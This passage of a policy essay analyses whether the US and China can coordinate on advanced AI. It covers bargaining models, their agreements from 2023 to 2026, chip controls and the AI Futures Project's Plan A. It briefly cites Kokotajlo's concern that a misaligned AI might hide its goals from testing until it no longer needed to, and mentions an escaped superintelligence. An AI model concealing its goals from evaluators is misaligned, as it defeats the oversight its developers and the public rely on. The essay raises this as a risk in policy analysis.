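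As a possible remedy, Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. But states would need that help before AGI arrived, while they were deciding whether to let the shift happen.

### How far power would shift

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power this far between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state's safety used to depend on the size of its economy and forces compared with its enemies', but that this is no longer true of a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. The far larger US arsenal has also given the United States no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling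 match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

AGI could overturn this only by making possible either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. If a country built a much better missile shield, Fearon expects its rival would find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as smuggling small devices into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Like Mazarr, Fearon expects people and factories to take time to turn AGI's ideas into working weapons, which would slow any shift in power.

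In the earlier example, nuclear weapons would change two numbers, and either change would be enough to make a peaceful bargain possible. First, they would increase A's losses from attacking. If those losses were 25 instead of 15, an attack would be worth only 35 to A, and B could prevent it with concessions that brought A up to 37. Second, nuclear weapons would limit how far A could fall. If B could never push A below 40%, A could get up to 46 by waiting, which is better than the 45 it would get by attacking with the original losses of 15.

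Nuclear weapons help less in disputes over territory that a state would not risk nuclear war to hold. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve China's targeting in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, and that a lead in cyberwarfare could temporarily make conventional forces much stronger. A commitment problem could therefore arise over Taiwan even if both homelands were safe.

Fearon's argument is also less certain for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to be sure of Fearon's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that deterrence would fail. Because leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller argues, a false belief that deterrence would fail could be enough to provoke an attack.

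Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI could become a threat in its own right. His argument therefore reduces the gains from winning but not the danger of losing control of AI. If governments accepted his argument, they would move closer to a coordination game.

### Whether speed shortens the danger or causes it

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in the same collection, disagree about whether a fast race is safer. Kreps thinks it could be, because it would shorten the period in which rivals have to guess at each other's strength. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises, including over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects that AGI, once it arrives, will make rivals misread each other less often by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate.

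Her argument assumes that governments can see signs of one another's progress, such as test results and the amount of computing used. She concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so the dangerous period to be shortened is a long one.

Brundage expects far less time and thinks speed is itself dangerous. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argued that competition was already leading companies to cut corners. He noted that some had once held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if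 others did.

Brundage also fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. He thinks the balance in AI could change within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers spent years developing ways to live with each other's nuclear weapons.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that uncertainty about capabilities brings a 2% chance of war each year. The total chance of war is then 33% over a slow 20-year route to AGI and 10% over a fast five-year race. The race is safer unless rushing adds more than about a 26% chance of some other disaster. If the slow route takes only ten years, its chance of war is 18%, and the race is safer only if rushing adds less than about 10%. Kreps's case is therefore much stronger if AGI is a long way off.

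Her timeline of 15 to 30 years looks long given recent progress, but at least one of Brundage's predictions was too early. He expected AI to be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025. In late 2026, OpenAI's agents still could not complete more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

The evidence is less encouraging about the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Anthropic invited METR to study its progress and then removed evidence that might have helped other developers. If new models also keep getting harder to test, governments could become less sure of one another's capabilities as AGI approaches. Brundage wants common safety standards, audits to check that they are met, and rewards for meeting them. He points out that past arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so a very fast race might leave too little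 time to build the transparency that both he and Kreps want.

### Whether a close race favours a truce

If the United States and China are nearly level in AI, each has a strong reason to want a truce and a strong temptation to break one. Goldstein and Salib (2025) emphasise the reason for a truce in their Lawfare essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

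The case for a truce depends on the states being risk-averse, meaning that they would accept a lower average payoff to avoid the worst outcome. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 100 and the loser nothing, while a truce gives each state 50. If each state values a payoff at its square root, the truce is worth about 7.1 and a race between equals is worth 5. A state would prefer to race only if its chance of winning were above about 71%.

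In several of the models described earlier, near-parity encourages racing. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state only one discovery behind would rather race than accept a bargain. Roussel and colleagues find that equal states may race or pause, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be.

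Goldstein and Salib assume the two states can cancel the race together, whereas in these models each state chooses for itself. Suppose a state could secretly break the truce and raise its chance of winning to 90%. Cheating would then be worth 9 to it, compared with 7.1 for keeping its word. Both states would prefer the truce to an open race, but each would prefer cheating to the truce, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But when one state is far ahead, extra effort is less likely to change who wins.

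The incentive to break a truce also depends on how the value of a lead grows with its size. In a footrace, a narrow win is as good as a wide one, so extra effort matters most when the runners are level. Goldstein and Salib think AI may have "momentum", meaning each step ahead is worth more than the last. For example, a 5% lead might bring a 5% gain and a 10% lead a 20% gain. Level competitors would then gain little from the next step, so a state that could get only 5% ahead before its rival noticed would have little reason to break a truce.

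But if AI speeds up its own development, a 5% lead today may become a 10% lead next year, so the first step could be worth much more than it seems. Goldstein and Salib reply that the rival can keep up by matching the investment. That might stop either state from pulling ahead, but they would still be racing if they kept matching each other's investment.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint frontier AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control for both governments. Each country would get new systems at the same time, so neither would have to rely on a promise about how its rival would use a later advantage. This directly addresses the commitment problem, as long as no secret project overtakes the laboratory. Goldstein and Salib argue that the most powerful systems will need industrial facilities too large to hide, and that governments would need to monitor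 only the best models. Better algorithms could weaken that safeguard by letting smaller projects catch up.

The leading state must also want a truce. In the square-root example, an American government that put its chance of winning at 60% would accept an equal split, but one that put it at 80% would refuse. China would accept in both cases. China could offer the more confident American government 65 of the 100 units, which both sides would prefer to racing, though the American government only slightly. But the American government would then have to trust China to honour those terms after it had caught up.

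## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Since 2023 the two governments have endorsed a few statements about the dangers of AI, started talks and promised to set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of this comes close to a joint laboratory or obliges either country to slow the development of advanced AI.

### Shared statements in 2023 and 2024

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named loss of control, cyberattacks and biotechnology among their concerns. They promised to keep discussing the risks but accepted no limits on what they could build.

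In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first bilateral talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) says that the meeting made AI a standing item in official dialogue. That seems overstated, since the two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

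In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls this a signed agreement, but the two governments only recorded it in their separate accounts of the meeting. It still went further than the Geneva talks, because each government publicly accepted the same limit on its own forces. Washington gave up little by making this promise, because human control of nuclear weapons was already American policy and few leaders anywhere would want to hand that decision to a machine. Neither government has a way to check that the other is keeping the promise.

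### Opposite directions in 2025

The Trump administration had much less interest in international rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. In July, three days after the administration published its plan for "Winning the Race", the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai. China also published an action plan that called for common safety standards and help for developing countries.

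A joint institution is at the top of the ladder of cooperation, but this proposal would have required far less of its members than the Baruch Plan. Members would mainly have shared technology and coordinated rules, and each would have kept control of its own AI programme. The proposal also suited China's interests. Werbach expected Chinese influence in international organisations to grow as the United States turned away from them, though he thought the organisations might matter less.

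He attributes the difference to how each government sees the race. The Biden administration thought the United States could lead a race with no visible end, and Xi has urged China to "take the lead" without mentioning a final victory. The Trump administration thinks one country can win. In the models discussed earlier, restraint is usually harder to sustain when the race ends in a single victory, so the change in the American view matters even if neither country's technology has changed.

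After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides said they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, according to Sun. The two countries also agreed to a truce in their trade war that month, and trade officials later took over the AI talks.

### The agreement of September 2026

The two presidents called for further talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The next recorded step came on 20 September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade negotiations. China Daily's report on the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on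 AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Trump and Xi approved the results in Washington that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
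| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |

The two accounts match closely in substance, which is some evidence that the governments agreed on these points. The difference in terminology is minor for now but could cause trouble later, because governments that wanted to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would need another word for it.

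The governments differ more on where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). At an AI conference in Shanghai that July, Xi had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Washington therefore wants the talks only to manage risk, while Beijing wants them to bring wider cooperation and perhaps more influence over the rules.

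The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel if an incident looked like an attack.

### What the agreement leaves undefined

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Stan reported that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo's suggested trigger, an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country,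 is much broader.

The choice of threshold would determine how often the two governments used the channel. With Triolo's threshold, officials might use it regularly and learn which warnings to believe. With a national-security threshold, the first real message might arrive during a grave crisis, before either side had learned how honest the other was. But a low threshold would also require each government to admit more failures to its rival, and officials could miss an important warning among trivial ones.

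It is also unclear who would answer a message. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two presidents. The mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November, and the two countries still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

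Bessent and He, the two officials most involved, are economic policymakers who deal with each other mainly on trade. They meet often, which helps, but a collapse of the trade talks could also interrupt the AI talks, perhaps just when an incident was most likely to cause suspicion.

Berkowitz pointed out that the agreement does not settle what kind of notification each side would give the other. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release has the same gap. A description of a test would mainly reveal what its author is worried about, while the test's results on an unreleased model would show how capable that model was. In some of the models of rivalry described earlier, that kind of knowledge makes close rivals take more risks. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but only if the two sides protect sensitive information.

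### What happened in November

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the new dialogue, so the promised November exchange may have consisted only of this summit and the preparations for it. They also did not announce that the incident channel had begun to work or that officials had exchanged testing methods.

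China pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The most specific result is an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. Bessent described this understanding to CNBC the next day.

Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said only that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule, but it could comply with the last if a general had ordered the operation. The last version would fit more easily with American plans, because in September the Pentagon had announced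 an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

This understanding covers far more of each country's forces than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis. Both governments put the nuclear promise in writing, while the only detailed account of the new understanding comes from an American official's television interview.

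Before the summit, American, Chinese and Russian officials worked on a possible understanding about AI in nuclear command and control, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Зеркало.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (Okaz's *البيت الأبيض*). It is unclear whether the dialogue will cover AI.

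The table places each step on the ladder described at the start.

| Date | Step | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Talks |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Talks |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Parallel restraint, unverified |
| July 2025 | China's proposed organisation | Joint institution, proposed but not agreed with Washington |
| May 2026 | Instruction to arrange further talks | Talks |
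| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Talks, and an incident channel not yet working in mid-November |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Parallel restraint, unverified and reported orally |

The two countries have reached the third rung only on how their armed forces use AI. On the development of advanced AI, they have gone no further than talks and a promised channel. None of their steps so far includes verified limits.

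### The conflict over chips

American export controls remain the largest open dispute between the two countries over AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has several times changed which chips are covered. In December 2025 the controls still covered Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). By November 2026 the H200, sold under licence, was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could legally get. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they will no longer be the best.

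On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule targeting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect the day Trump met Xi. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

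That same week the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported.

None of this stopped the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account. The two governments seem able to discuss incidents separately from their dispute over chips, at least while doing so requires little of them.

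Keeping the two apart would be much harder in negotiations on limiting AI development. China would see a cap on training as a way to make the American lead permanent, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. It would probably ask for chips in return. The United States would then have to strengthen its rival's AI industry in exchange for a promise it could not yet verify.

The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, had warned in December 2025 that American chipmakers risked losing the Chinese market permanently, Pakistan Today reported. Both men had an interest in what they said, since Bessent was defending the controls and Xin was arguing for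 fewer of them.

If China became self-sufficient in chips, the United States could no longer support an agreement by offering chips as a reward or withholding them as a penalty. Inspectors could also no longer rely on a supply chain that runs through a few companies outside China, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses to count new chips. The longer the controls encourage China to replace American suppliers, the harder it may therefore become to reach an agreement that depends on tracking chips.

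### Trump's refusal to slow down

The American president has consistently wanted to win, but his position on rules has varied. In his speech at the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, although he also called for care with its "bad elements". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd).

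These remarks are compatible if Trump means that he will accept rules that place little burden on American companies. The results so far fit that reading. An incident channel barely affects how fast a company can develop its next model, whereas pacing or a pause would directly threaten the value Trump wants to protect.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, would go further. She has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, but the party may not share her view. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the elections had reduced Trump's ability to deliver what he promises China. A Congress more worried about AI could therefore also be less willing to support his agreements with Beijing.

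### How analysts read the record

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA.

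Kyle Chan agrees that an arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump's belief in a comfortable American lead makes talks easier, because it gives the president more freedom to approve them (The Straits Times). If both analysts are right, a wide gap reassures Washington, while a narrow one encourages Beijing to keep trying. Further Chinese progress could then make Trump less willing to talk, even though it would bring the two countries closer to the balance that Goldstein and Salib expect to favour a truce.

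Other American specialists set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. The history so far gives her view limited support. The 2026 understanding on military AI extends the principle behind the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks led to no second meeting, and new officials had to start again under a different president.

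Sun makes a Chinese case for doing more, arguing that the two countries should think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors because neither can deal alone with loss of control, AI-assisted terrorism or deepfakes that damage public trust. He would start with common ways of classifying and assessing these risks. He is cautious about military AI because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness and the two sides lack trust. He wants them to build on principles they already share, for instance by asking Britain, France and Russia to endorse human control of nuclear weapons.

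Sun also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests officials instead break the path from deployment to decision into steps, identify the risks at each one and agree on red lines. This would make the 2024 promise more useful, because a human who approves a launch after an AI system has gathered, selected and interpreted all the evidence may have little real control.

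Sun shows that the countries have interests in common, which few people dispute, but he does not explain why either would give up much to protect them. Calling a competitor a fellow risk bearer does not change the shared danger or the gain from racing. Much of what Sun proposes, such as using AI to forecast disasters or improve education, requires no restraint. These projects might build trust, but two governments could complete all of them while racing to superintelligence.

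Sun sees the commitments made after Busan as a sign that Washington recognises the need for engagement whichever party is in power. Several analysts who spoke to CNA put more weight on the two leaders. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said Beijing regards Trump as a check on more hostile voices in Washington. That would make the present arrangement fragile, because Trump leaves office in January 2029 and advanced AI may arrive later.

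### Which mechanisms the record tests

An incident channel would be useful to both governments in any of the four games described at the start. Even in deadlock, neither wants to fight a war over an accident. The September agreement is therefore good evidence only that both see some danger of misunderstanding and consider a warning system worth the small effort. It cannot show that the countries have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game.

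The evidence for the threat of retaliation is better, though it comes from trade, where each side seems to moderate its behaviour partly because the other can hurt it in return. The truce of October 2025 has survived several disputes, and the two sides have extended it to 10 January 2027. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the summit, saying he did not want to insult China just before arriving (HeadTopics). China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis thinks reimposing its controls on rare earths would destroy the truce (The Straits Times).

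The threat of retaliation works more easily in trade than in AI development. A government usually publishes its tariffs and export rules, so its rival can respond within days, and no single round decides the contest. A training run could stay hidden for months and might produce a lead that retaliation could not reverse. Success with minerals and tariffs is therefore weak evidence that the same threat would restrain a race to superintelligence.

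The United States and China have not agreed to anything that requires verification, so their record does not show whether verification would work. Public statements about the talks do not show whether fear of sabotage influenced either side, and the influence of the 2026 incidents is also uncertain. Both the new dialogue and the tighter chip controls coincided with rapid progress in AI, as one would expect if that progress made AI seem both more dangerous and more valuable.

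A step that required sacrifice would be far more informative, such as a government delaying a model because of an understanding with its rival, or letting foreign experts examine an incident at one of its own companies. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires. They could start with the much easier step of naming the people who will answer the incident channel and the events that require its use.

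## The argument that coordination will come too late

At the pace of the past three years, the United States and China are a long way from any binding limit on advanced AI. One argument holds that they will get there only when it no longer helps. It has five premises:

1. States restrain themselves only once the danger is plain.
2. The danger becomes plain only near the point of no return.
3. Agreements, and the means of verifying them, take years.
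4. AI improves faster than that.
5. After some point, restraint no longer helps.

Different writers supply different premises, and the argument depends on all five. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole argument about 33% likely to hold. The chance of timely cooperation could still be below 67%, since the two states might fail to agree for other reasons.

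### Waiting for an alarm

The first two premises draw heavily on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky (2017) began *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Groups of three students completed questionnaires while smoke filled the room, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. The students were watching one another to see whether it was acceptable to worry.

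A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects signs before AGI arrives but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what the signs mean. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people who wait will act, at best, when it is "too late to help much".

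He also argued that even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that people judge the distance to a breakthrough by how hard the work feels with today's tools, and that only those inside the leading project know how close it is. He cites a survey of 352 AI researchers whose forecast for when machines would outperform people at all work was 121 years away with one wording of the question and 44 with another.

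Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, gives a more recent reason to expect late warnings. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that a very capable system with the wrong goals might realise they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. Testing would then miss the problem, which would become obvious only after it was too late to correct.

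Yudkowsky was trying to persuade researchers to start work early. His examples show that arrival dates are hard to predict, but not that governments ignore a danger until it arrives. In August 1939, the same year Fermi was so doubtful, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the work grew into the Manhattan Project. His government responded years before a bomb existed, on evidence that experts still disputed, but it responded by starting to build one. An early warning about AI could likewise lead governments to start building the technology they were warned about.

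States have sometimes accepted limits before a danger appeared. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had adopted them widely. But these agreements mostly required states to give up weapons they could easily do without. The first premise is more convincing when restraint requires major sacrifices, as a limit on advanced AI would for both countries.

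### How long agreements take

Talks can fail before they reach the difficult questions if the two sides want to discuss different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

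The table compares the length of some past negotiations with METR's four-month doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The comparison assumes that the doubling would have continued at this rate throughout the talks.

| Negotiation | Length | Growth in task length over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Final Moscow round of the test ban, July 1963 | Under two weeks | About 6% |
| New START, limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, 2009–10 | About 11 months | More than sixfold |
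| Any talks lasting one year | 12 months | Eightfold |
| First US-Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences, 1969–72 | 30 months | About 180-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first American draft, 1965–68 | Just under 3 years | About 400-fold |
| Test ban as a whole, 1958–63 | Almost 5 years | About 20,000-fold |

Such extrapolations mean little over long periods, as the last rows show. If a system could do tasks that take a person one day when the test-ban talks began, and the trend held, it could do tasks that take a person about 78 years by the time the talks ended. Nobody could test that, and nobody knows whether the trend would last so long. An eightfold increase in task length also does not make AI eight times as dangerous. An agreement would be in time only if the talks finished before AI crossed some dangerous threshold, and the growth rate alone cannot show when that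 will happen.

The length of a negotiation is not fixed either. The final round of the test-ban talks was short because the two sides had dropped the disputed part. New START was quick partly because the negotiators could build on an earlier treaty. But the table includes only talks that succeeded, so it omits cases like the Baruch Plan, which never produced a treaty.

States can also pause an activity quickly while they negotiate a slower treaty, as they did with nuclear testing in late 1958, when the test-ban talks began. But each side could detect most large explosions from abroad, so that pause was much easier to check than a pause in AI training would be.

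Verification adds its own delay. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the AI Futures Project's plan, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology to monitor data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If governments start only when the danger is plain, negotiate for a year and then spend 18 months building the monitoring equipment, they need two and a half years of warning. If the equipment already exists, they need one year, and if they have also settled most of the terms, perhaps three months. If the warning time is equally likely to be anything from nothing to three years, their chances of being in time are 17%, 67% and 92% respectively. The figures in this example are invented, but they show how much the third premise depends on what governments do before the danger is plain.

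### Whether there is a point of no return

The fifth premise is clearly true if a superintelligence has escaped and cannot be stopped, because an agreement signed afterwards would come too late to prevent anything. It is also true for the losing side if the winner's lead is so large that the winner no longer needs to bargain.

The spread of the technology closes off cooperation more gradually. Alexander argues that once someone can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, two states that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. Until then, each year of delay makes monitoring harder and restraint less valuable, but a limit on the largest data centres still slows the most capable projects.

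The final stage of AI development may be different. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes a forecast from the AI Futures Project in which only two months separate AI that outperforms the best human experts from superintelligence. If that is right, governments that waited for expert-level AI before opening talks would have time for negotiations as short as the Moscow round, but not as long as those for New START. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, they would have much longer. The premise that restraint will come too late thus depends heavily on a forecast about the final stage, for which there is the least evidence.

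### Plan A as a timetable

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes in detail how an agreement might still arrive in time. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the two governments delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
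| 2029 | The new president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts |
| Soon afterwards | Both countries declare their computing power and pause new training |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of the best human experts, whose AI equivalents work on safety |
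| 2040 | Governments hand some critical controls to AI they have judged safe, and superintelligence follows |

A series of shocks, similar to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, persuades the American government to act. The president concludes that racing has left the government without control, but that slowing down alone would give China an advantage. China has similar fears about the technology. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

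Enforcement starts with inspectors tracking chips, much as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. According to Alexander, the project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each state then moves these chips to data centres that the other can audit. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

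The two countries would also practise "total research transparency". AI companies would publish their methods and research, but not the finished models, and either government could object to something it saw. If the agreement collapsed, "mutually assured compute destruction" would prevent a faster race. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's forces. A state would destroy its own machines before letting the other seize them.

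Plan A accepts much of the argument that coordination comes late. In its scenario, governments act only after several shocks, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They make up for lost time by stopping AI development first, using crude checks that chips are only running existing models, and negotiating the lasting rules afterwards. This reverses the usual order and resembles the nuclear testing pause of 1958.

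Even the group's own forecasts leave little time. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that it happens before the new president takes office in January 2029. A government might still stop in time, since automated research is not yet superintelligence, but progress would already be accelerating.

The group does not claim that success is likely. Kokotajlo puts the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, and the chance of total catastrophe if it does at about 15%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual members of the team put the chance of adoption at 3–15%, and that by their analysis the agreement has a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, which falls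 within both ranges, the chance that the deal is struck and survives its first decade intact is about 5%.

Friedman also doubts the schedule. By the project's own assessment, much of the essential work on verification has not started or is not on track, yet the scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. His objection directly supports the third premise. It also implies that money spent on monitoring equipment now would do more than the same amount spent in 2029.

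### Whether a bargain exists

Extra time is useful only if there is an agreement both states would accept. Friedman argues that Plan A wrongly assumes a shared danger is enough to produce one. The plan attracts China by offering access to American research and time for Chinese companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. An agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer less capable AI that they controlled themselves.

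Suppose an agreement would give the two states 100 units of value to divide. If the United States will not accept less than 60 and China will not accept less than 50, no division satisfies both, however good the monitoring is. But what each will accept depends on what it expects without an agreement. If both came to see the race as likely to end in disaster, the United States might settle for 45 and China for 40, and many divisions would work. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day someone signed. This supports the first premise, since the two states might be able to reach a bargain only once they fear disaster.

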